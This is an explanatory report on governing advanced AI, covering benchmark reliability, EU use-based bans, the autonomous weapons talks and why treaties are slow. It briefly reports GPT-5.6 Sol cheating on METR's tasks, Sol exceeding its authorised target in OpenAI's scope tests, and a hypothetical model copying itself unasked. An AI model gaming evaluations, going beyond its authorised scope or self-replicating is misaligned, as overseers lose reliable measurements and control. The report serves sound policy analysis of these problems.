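The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model plays unfamiliar games and must work out the rules. In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, attributes the difference to the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes it chose to keep. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work.

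The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. The model mattered too, contrary to that headline, since its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent in the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar improvement for Sol, also from retaining its reasoning and condensing long conversations.

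ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but suppose a treaty banned models that score above 80 percent on a hacking test, and a model's results varied as much as Astra's did. The model would be legal in one harness and illegal in the other. If the treaty prescribed a harness, inspectors in different countries could reproduce each other's results, but users might write a better harness a month later and push an approved model past the limit. If inspectors instead had to look for the model's best performance, the result would depend on how hard they looked, and developers could dispute it. OpenAI published its settings when they raised its score, but under a treaty, developers would have a reason to keep their most effective settings secret, because a high score could get their product banned.

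A threshold also needs a test that the best models do not already pass. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached the limit of what several tests can measure, scoring 98 percent on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100 percent on the security test ExploitBench. Once the leading models all score close to 100 percent, a test can no longer distinguish a model just past the threshold from one far beyond it. A treaty body would have to keep designing harder tests, and the parties would have to accept each one.

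### When a model cheats on the test

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, met a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR expresses ability as a *time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with an eleven-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person eleven hours, however long the model itself needs.

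METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The result depended on what it did with those attempts. R&D World gives the three estimates:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

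METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. When it excluded the cheating, it lost the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a model as capable as Sol. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so the two higher estimates also extend the trend well beyond anything METR had tested.

Suppose a treaty banned models with a horizon of more than 40 hours, about one working week. Sol would be well below the limit if inspectors counted cheating as failure and far above it if they counted it as success. Negotiators could write a scoring rule into the treaty, but they would have to decide what cheating shows about a model's abilities. A model that exploits a loophole has not done the task, but it may have shown the kind of skill that worries governments.

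If inspectors left out the cheating, neither they nor OpenAI could prove whether Sol exceeded the 40-hour limit, because the confidence interval extends far above and below it. Developers might then be unable to release any leading model if the treaty required them to prove compliance, while inspectors might be unable to stop one if they had to prove a violation.

METR also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. A treaty inspector would need similar access but could hardly let the company approve the findings.

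Tests give clearer results for weaker models. Under any reasonable scoring rule, a small model from several years ago would fall far short of 40 hours. But a treaty would matter most for the strongest models, and the tests are least reliable for those.

### Abilities that arrive together

Even a perfect test would not let developers remove one ability and keep the rest. OpenAI claims that Astra leads the field in operating computers, software engineering, cybersecurity and science, and it makes sense that these abilities would develop together. Attacking a network and maintaining a company's software both require a model to read unfamiliar code, use software tools, plan many steps and recover from mistakes. A strict limit on hacking ability might therefore prohibit the best programming models too.

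Attack and defence overlap even more closely. A security team searching its own code for flaws to fix does much the same work as an intruder searching that code for flaws to exploit, until one of them finds a flaw. A hospital with old software might want the best flaw-finding model available, and a treaty banning such models could leave it less safe if criminals kept using them.

States have restricted particular applications of general-purpose technologies before. CNAS gives the examples of exploding bullets and poison gas, which states banned without having to restrict civilian chemistry. But a gas shell is a separate object that someone has to manufacture on purpose, whereas attackers and defenders may use the same weights in a general model.

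Developers can add safeguards, for example by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its answers or limiting who may use it, but the underlying ability remains in the weights. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether inspectors should test a model with its safeguards or without them. The first test would show what an ordinary customer can do with the model, and the second what a thief could do after removing the safeguards. The second test is also more useful for an open-weight model.

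A treaty could also limit what a model tends to do instead of what it can do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, while OpenAI reports 0 percent for Astra. If tests outside OpenAI confirm that result, a developer can make a model less likely to exceed its intended scope while also making it more capable. A rule based on such a test would not restrict useful abilities, but it would do little to stop a person from deliberately directing a model at a forbidden target.

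### Banning uses without measuring ability

Lawmakers can avoid much of the measurement problem by prohibiting what people do with AI. The European Union's AI Act has banned a list of practices since February 2025, including certain kinds of social scoring and, with some exceptions, using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school. None of these bans depends on an AI system's score on a general test of ability.

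The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on those that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not consented. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both bans began to apply as planned on 2 December 2026.

The regulation explicitly allows companies to develop the technical ability to generate images. "Capability alone does not engage the prohibition," the law firm William Fry writes in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A person or organisation that uses an AI system breaks the rule only if its purpose is to make the forbidden material, so accidental results do not count. A company that puts a system on the market breaks the rule if it intends the system to produce such material. It also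 breaks the rule if it lacks adequate safeguards against the material and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.

The rule on foreseeable outcomes does require some measurement. Regulators must check whether users can repeatedly obtain the material and whether the company's filters reliably stop them, but they do not need a score that divides lawful models from unlawful ones. The regulation treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The standard can therefore rise as methods improve, without new legislation, but companies have less certainty about what they must do. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft when the bans took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times'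 *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. On the first day of the bans, nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU, a German think tank found, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the bodies that supervise the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline. These findings are too early to show how well the bans will work once regulators begin to enforce them.

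Treaty negotiators could borrow parts of this approach. They could forbid governments to let AI order a nuclear launch, and require companies to guard against foreseeable help with biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention already defines its central ban partly by purpose. But European regulators have powers over companies that no international body has over a nuclear-armed state, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Fines can deter further abusive apps, but penalties imposed after an engineered pandemic would come too late.

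A ban on uses also assumes that someone is using the system for a forbidden purpose. If a model copied itself to another computer without being asked, there might be no such user. A treaty could hold the developer responsible for failing to prevent a foreseeable outcome, as the EU does. But to enforce that rule before release, inspectors would have to establish whether the model can replicate and whether its safeguards would stop it, so they would again need a test of ability.

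## What have the autonomous weapons talks produced?

States have been trying to limit autonomous weapons for longer than any other use of AI. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject in 2013. By the end of 2026 they had agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, but not on any binding rules to limit them.

### Thirteen years of meetings

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the process from three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which has met each year since 2017. In its first report, the group affirmed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. By 2018 delegates had sorted their options into four: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further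 discussion of how existing law applies, or no new measures. The parties endorsed guiding principles in 2019, but the group could not agree on recommendations in 2021, and in 2022 delegations were still discussing much the same options.

In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a document with no legal force, so governments that opposed a treaty could take part without conceding anything. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" that delegates revised over the next three years. They had ten days of formal meetings each year, as well as informal consultations.

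The description of the human role was among the most disputed points. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected. That week, the number of states ready to begin negotiating on the basis of the rolling text rose from just over 40 to more than 70. The United States later accepted a report that refers to "control and human judgment".

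The group's mandate expired on Friday 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch proposed that afternoon to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention under which a meeting that runs past midnight still counts as the same day. This probably explains why the report is officially dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

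### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The group's definition, which diplomats call a characterisation, had mostly taken shape by December 2025. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" while it does so. Delegates amended this wording before adopting it, and In den Bosch explained the most important changes on the last afternoon.

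An opening clause, still in square brackets in December, limited the definition to the scope of the CCW, which deals with weapons in armed conflict. The definition would therefore not cover police use of the same drone against a crowd. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and attends the talks as an observer, considers such use a real risk once the weapons exist.

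The weapon and its technology must form a "functionally integrated combination", but they need not share a casing. A drone with a camera, a computer on the ground and a separate gun could therefore form one system. Software that only proposes targets for people to approve seems to fall outside the definition, because a person still intervenes in selecting them. This is a large gap, because Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying The Guardian. The definition would not cover those strikes if an officer approved each target, however hastily.

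Delegates also had to choose whether to define the weapons by purpose or by capability. The December draft had "can", and the September wording is "is capable of". In den Bosch put on record that these words apply to everything after them, and that the group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A drone that a pilot normally steers therefore counts if it also has a mode in which it finds and attacks targets alone. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, defines the weapons by their purpose. A capability test stops a manufacturer from escaping the definition by calling the autonomous mode a backup. But it makes the category very wide, and an owner could move a weapon in or out of it by changing the software.

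To count as autonomous, a weapon has to work without a human operator only while it identifies, selects and engages the target. People can still build it, launch it and specify what it should look for. The December draft explicitly included systems for which an operator sets the parameters of the target. Otherwise hardly any weapon would qualify, because someone always sets those parameters.

In September the paragraph also contained the phrase "specific group of targets", apparently as an exception. In den Bosch explained that it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. An officer who sees a column of tanks and fires homing missiles at it has chosen such a group. If the officer instead sends drones to destroy any tank they find in a district, he or she has named only a category. The drones select which tanks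 to hit, so they remain within the definition.

This exception is hard to reconcile with a test of capability, because the same missile might be able to do both jobs. It is also unclear how exactly the officer must have identified the column, or what happens if the tanks are among civilian lorries by the time the missile arrives. Much may depend on In den Bosch's explanation, which Ireland said accompanies the definition and Colombia wants to build on in future work.

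The word "lethal" caused a separate dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts one objection, that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects. In den Bosch kept the word but added that a system still counts even when its use kills no one. An early version defined lethality as the capacity to cause death, but he later removed that sentence. The wording therefore covers a drone that attacks radar stations, but it is less clear whether it covers a weapon that could never kill a person.

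The definition does not mention AI. A fairly simple sensor and computer could meet it, and nobody needs to test how intelligent the system is. The group thus avoided having to measure a general model's abilities, and progress in AI will not make the definition obsolete. But the definition covers both a system that recognises tanks reliably and one that confuses them with tractors, so any rule about accuracy has to come from other parts of the text.

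Finally, the December draft allowed states to modify the definition later and to exclude certain types of system. Ship-mounted guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would be an obvious candidate for exclusion. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the definition as descriptive and as not prejudging future understandings. No government had to give up a weapon to accept the definition, which must have made agreement easier.

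### What the experts kept and what they dropped

The adopted report affirms that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that control and human judgement are needed to comply with it, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It also contains measures to reduce risks such as bias, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The December prohibitions already consisted largely of existing law. For example, they forbade the use of inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons, which would be illegal even without a new instrument.

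Several provisions that went further disappeared by the end of the final session. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the table at the last minute. The group dropped:

- a duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully;
- a ban on using them when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires;
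- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- legal reviews of systems after modification, and human authorisation for material changes to a system's mission or targets;
- references to design and development, and to ethical considerations.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, shows how a provision could be dropped over its wording without the idea behind it being rejected. In den Bosch said that some delegations would not accept "shall" in a much-debated paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, but he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already had. He therefore deleted the paragraph and left the matter to possible later negotiations. Austria regretted the deletion and identified the paragraph as the one on manufacturing.

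The ICRC had wanted a stronger text even before these cuts. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's lawyers find it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude objects such as a bus that carries troops in the morning but may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts of the text had contained this second restriction.

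### What governments wanted next

The week after the experts finished, governments discussed the next mandate at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript of that debate, gives the states' positions in their own words.

| Speaker | View of new rules | Next mandate |
|---|---|---|
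| Russia | No convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions; each state should choose its own forms of human control | A new mandate for the experts, as a forum for discussion |
| United States | Did not say whether an instrument should be binding; wanted more work on how existing law applies | Probably several years, with more sessions and specialist subgroups |
| Israel | Stressed that the report does not prejudge the nature of its recommendations | Further discussion in the CCW |
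| China | Supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW | One that all parties can accept |
| United Kingdom | Wanted work grounded in humanitarian law; did not call for a treaty | One that builds on the report and keeps broad support |
| Germany | Wanted a "meaningful instrument", without specifying its legal form | One that deepens the work |
| France | Wanted both prohibitions and regulations | Could be a negotiating mandate, but open to whatever wins consensus |
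| Austria | Wanted a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones | Negotiations; no more deliberation |
| ICRC (observer) | Binding protocol, including bans on anti-personnel and unpredictable systems | Immediate negotiations |

Press accounts of the November conference are less consistent. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement, and An ninh Thủ đô's *Quy định pháp lý về vũ khí tự hành sát thương* adds Israel. Antena 3 first counts the European states and China among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, then lists Britain, France and Germany among those that opposed binding rules. European states had no single position in September, when Austria, Ireland and Norway pressed for negotiations while Britain and Germany did not commit themselves. China did not ask for a treaty then,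 but its brief statement was compatible with one. Governments may have changed their positions by November.

States other than the largest military powers also resisted a treaty. Türkiye said that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument or form the basis for one. India wanted deliberations to continue and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore said that many see a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but argued that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

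Much of this disagreement was about whether states should settle their differences before negotiations or during them. The United States listed questions that it said needed more time, including how to review modified weapons. Norway and the ICRC answered that negotiators could resolve such questions while drafting the instrument. New Zealand, Switzerland and Brazil said that simply renewing the old mandate would not be enough. Longer preparation might produce clearer rules and bring in more of the major powers, but it also gives a government that wants no rules an easy way to delay them.

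### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Antena 3 reported that they wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and that the United States, reluctant to accept one, proposed allowing five years to establish a mandate.

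Most governments sided with the seven, although the published counts measure different things. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The vote took place in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. All UN members can vote there, and the resolution needed only a majority but is not binding. At the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, while Antena 3 reports over 100. In the CCW, however, the proposal could pass only if none of the 128 parties objected.

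Russia led the opposition. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept. Procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply the CCW's existing protocols, which is one of the conference's normal tasks. Campaigners and observers were excluded from many discussions. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president to protest the exclusion of states that are not parties to the convention.

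On 21 November, the conference adopted a compromise that gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, explained that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The instrument is to address how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

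Antena 3 reports that the consensus rule has kept the CCW from adopting any new law regulating weapons for 30 years. That figure is right for new restrictions on a type of weapon, which the parties last adopted in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. But in November 2003 they also adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, which entered into force in 2006. It mainly requires states to clear unexploded munitions and protect civilians from them after the fighting.

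### An achievement or a delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". She admitted that Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but stressed that the path to one was still open. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* quotes Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International as saying that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

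The wording gives Nakamitsu's view some support. From 2024 to 2026 the experts could only formulate elements that an instrument might contain. They must now work on the instrument itself, starting from an agreed definition, so a government that wants to prevent a treaty can no longer rely on the absence of a text. The experts must also make a recommendation about the instrument's legal form by a fixed date.

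But the new mandate keeps the consensus rule, under which the group lost many provisions in September. The instrument, or a recommendation to make it binding, could be lost the same way. The focus on applying humanitarian law may favour Russia's position that existing law is sufficient. A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people would go beyond existing law, and its supporters would have to win over the same governments that rejected milder provisions in 2026. Meanwhile, Stop Killer Robots says that armed forces are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, and governments will find a rule harder to accept once their armies depend on them.

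The majority has another option within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a procedure under Article 8 of the convention. One or more states can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all parties for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 parties agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Human Rights Watch reported in September that 70 parties supported negotiations, five more than this route requires. Some of them may hesitate to go ahead against the wishes of the major military powers. South Africa, for instance, wants negotiations but values the CCW because it brings together states with very different military capabilities.

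## Why is multilateral negotiation slow, and what moves faster?

States took up autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, and their latest mandate runs until the end of 2028. Governments needed only nine months of talks in 1986 and 1987 to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Negotiators can remove some causes of delay, but doing so usually has drawbacks.

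### Causes of delay

Before states can negotiate, they have to agree on a mandate for the talks, and a government that dislikes the likely result can start resisting then. An extreme example is the proposed ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that now has 65 members, agreed to negotiate the ban in March 1995. The mandate left open whether the treaty would also cover existing stocks. Pakistan, the main objector since 2009, fears that a ban on new production alone would leave it permanently behind India. The Conference also has to adopt a new programme of work by consensus every year, so Pakistan can block the talks without voting against a treaty. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998, but substantive negotiations have never begun.

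Even two willing governments need time to set up talks. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Their officials set it up four months later.

The consensus rule adds more delay as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 98 percent with two parties, but about 28 percent (0.99^128) with 128, the number in the CCW. Real governments influence each other, and a small state that objects alone will often drop its objection. A major power can hold out for years, so in practice the rule mostly protects powerful objectors. Negotiators also spend much of their time removing whatever might provoke an objection,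 as the CCW's experts did in September 2026.

Definitions take time to negotiate because each word can decide whose equipment a rule covers. Even the name of the technology is in dispute. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said in September 2026 that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, argues that the term "military AI" covers too many applications for one set of rules, and that rival governments often mean different things by words such as "responsibility".

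States are also reluctant to give up a weapon before they know how useful it is. Legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof separately studied past attempts at arms control, and CNAS reports that both found a weapon's effectiveness to be arguably the most important influence on whether states will restrict it. Nobody can yet say how effective AI will be in war, so a government that fears losing a decisive advantage has a reason to wait. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that the US Department of War's 2026 strategy accepts imperfectly aligned AI as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

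Uncertainty can also make agreement easier, at least for a while. In 1899, when nobody had a good way to bomb a city from the air, delegates at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By the time states renewed the ban in 1907, aircraft looked more useful, and France, Germany and Russia did not join.

Fear of undetected cheating is harder to overcome. Let B be what a state gains if both it and its rival hold back, compared with having no agreement. Let L be what it loses if it holds back alone, and q the chance that the rival secretly cheats. Signing is worthwhile on average if:

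(1 − q)B > qL, or q < B / (B + L)

If a government would lose nine times as much by holding back alone as it would gain from mutual restraint, it should sign an agreement only if it puts the chance that others will secretly cheat below 10 percent. This simple model leaves out the possibility of catching a cheat in time to respond, which would reduce the loss. Still, it explains why states may refuse an agreement that each of them would prefer to an arms race.

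Inspections can lower q, but negotiators have to agree on them first. CNAS notes that the openness that reassures a rival may also reveal a country's military weaknesses. The Soviet Union did not accept short-notice inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites until 1987, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took another five years to complete. Military AI may be harder still; Rosen considers it virtually impossible to verify from outside whether an army used AI in an attack.

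Finally, governments have to ratify the text. The cluster munitions convention needed ratification by any 30 countries to enter into force, the mine ban by any 40 and the Chemical Weapons Convention by any 65. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors during the negotiations. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, India never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Although the treaty is still not in force, only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons between 1999 and 2024. A treaty can therefore support restraint before it becomes binding, but inspections of suspicious sites under the test ban cannot start until it enters into force.

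### How long ten treaties took

The table lists the quickest agreements first. Durations run from the first formal session on a text or, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, from the first full draft by a major power. Campaigners and diplomats had often worked on the subject for years before that.

| Agreement | Start of talks | Adoption of text | Time to adoption | Entry into force |
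|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | 9 months | January 1989 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | 11 months | March 1999 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | May 2008 | 15 months | August 2010 |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | Early 1994 | October 1995 | About 20 months | July 1998 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | December 1971 | 2 years 5 months | March 1975 |
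| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | 2 years 8 months | Not in force |
| Arms Trade Treaty | July 2010 | April 2013 | 2 years 9 months | December 2014 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | June 1968 | 2 years 10 months | March 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | About 12 years | April 1997 |
| Fissile-material treaty | Mandate agreed in March 1995 | None | More than 31 years so far | None |

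A treaty's subject is a poor guide to how long it will take to negotiate. Biological and chemical weapons are similar enough that a single protocol banned the use of both in 1925, yet the later convention on biological weapons took less than three years to negotiate and the one on chemical weapons took about twelve. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little military use for them, and the superpowers then agreed on a ban without inspections. They valued chemical weapons more and argued about inspections for most of the 1980s.

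Nuclear arms control shows the same contrast. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the 1960s, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let both keep their own. A ban on producing fissile material would most restrict states still building up their arsenals, and one of them has been able to block the talks.

The Montreal Protocol was quick partly because industry's interests changed. In 1986 the main association of American producers and users dropped its opposition to international limits, and the largest producer, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. Scientists had also reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The mine and cluster munition treaties were quick because the governments most opposed to them did not take part.

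These cases suggest that aligned interests matter more than the subject of a treaty, though ten well-known treaties are not a random sample. It is also easy to infer that states' interests were aligned from the fact that they reached agreement. The pairs of similar weapons are the best evidence, because the technology within each pair is roughly the same.

On this view, the United States and China should be quickest to reach AI agreements about dangers from others. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said their talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither country would have to give up an advantage over the other to deal with these threats. They would find it much harder to agree on limits to their own armed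 forces.

### How far AI could move in two years

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how fast AI changes. METR found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and several later estimates are closer to four. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows over a two-year mandate by a factor of:

2^(24/d)

For d = 4 this comes to 64, and for d = 7 to about 11. If a model could handle 16-hour tasks at the start, its successors could handle tasks of about 1,000 hours (half a working year) in the first case and about 170 hours (roughly a working month) in the second.

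This is an extrapolation of a measure that METR can't read reliably above 16 hours with its present tasks, so nobody could currently confirm a figure of 1,000 hours. Progress might also slow, and a longer horizon does not make a model proportionally more dangerous. But even if negotiators agreed on a text in nine months, as they did for the Montreal Protocol, the horizon would grow almost fivefold in that time at the faster rate.

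Armed forces can also adopt AI much faster than diplomats can discuss it. Under the American strategy of 2026, the military must put frontier models into operational use within 30 days of their public release, Ariga reports. The CCW's experts met formally for a total of 30 days from 2024 to 2026. Diplomacy is therefore slow partly because there are few formal meetings. The final conferences on mines and cluster munitions each settled a text in less than three weeks of continuous work. More meetings would help when the remaining problems are technical, though they would not make an unwilling government agree.

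The comparison matters most for rules that depend on what AI can do, such as a limit on training or on a model's hacking ability, because technical progress can make them obsolete. Delay is also a problem for rules that stay relevant, such as human control of nuclear launches, because governments might build command systems that make them hard to follow.

### Treaties without the objectors

If a treaty is blocked in a body that requires consensus, its supporters can take it to one that decides by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. They borrowed this method from supporters of the test-ban treaty, who used it in 1996 after India blocked that treaty in the Conference on Disarmament.

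States can also negotiate in their own forum from the start. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 did. Norway organised similar talks on cluster munitions.

Such treaties bind only the states that ratify them. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so members may reconsider when a neighbour outside the treaty threatens them. Crootof argues that a ban is hardly successful if the states that make or use the weapon reject it.

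An AI treaty without the United States and China would not bind most leading developers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a treaty could still regulate what its members buy, deploy or allow into their markets, and it would provide definitions that other states might adopt later.

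### Agreeing on the details later

A *framework convention* lets states agree on general aims first and add specific duties in later protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to cooperate in protecting the ozone layer but didn't require specific cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added those cuts two years later. The CCW has the same structure, and each state can choose which of its protocols to accept but must accept at least two.

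Until a protocol enters into force, parties to a framework convention may have to do little more than meet and exchange information. The protocol can also take much longer than it did for ozone. States adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first protocol with binding limits on emissions did not enter into force until 2005.

A treaty can also put its technical details in annexes that parties can change without ratifying the treaty again. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can tighten limits on chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present and voting. The new limits normally take effect after six months and bind every party, including those that voted against them. Adding a new group of chemicals still requires an ordinary amendment and ratification.

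The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows quick changes to its list of chemicals. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding a family of such agents. The parties agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June without new ratifications.

An AI treaty could put compute thresholds, required tests or the list of monitored chips in annexes. Governments would then accept duties whose details they do not yet know, and their parliaments would lose a say in later changes. Governments will therefore probably insist on strict limits on what an annex can change. If they also demand a veto over each change, as the United States and China would have under MIRI's draft, much of the gain in speed would disappear.

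### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Two governments can announce an understanding as soon as their leaders accept it. The United States and China did this several times in the autumn of 2026, though with few details.

US and Chinese trade negotiators met from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry says in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that they agreed on an AI dialogue led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and held a first session. Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue that week in Washington and added a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ little apart from the name of the technology. For example, the US promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promises it "in November 2026".

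Such a channel could be useful if, for example, AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government currently has an obvious way to assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Both governments would also need to know when to use the channel. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer a call. The two statements do not settle these questions or commit either government to restricting any AI system.

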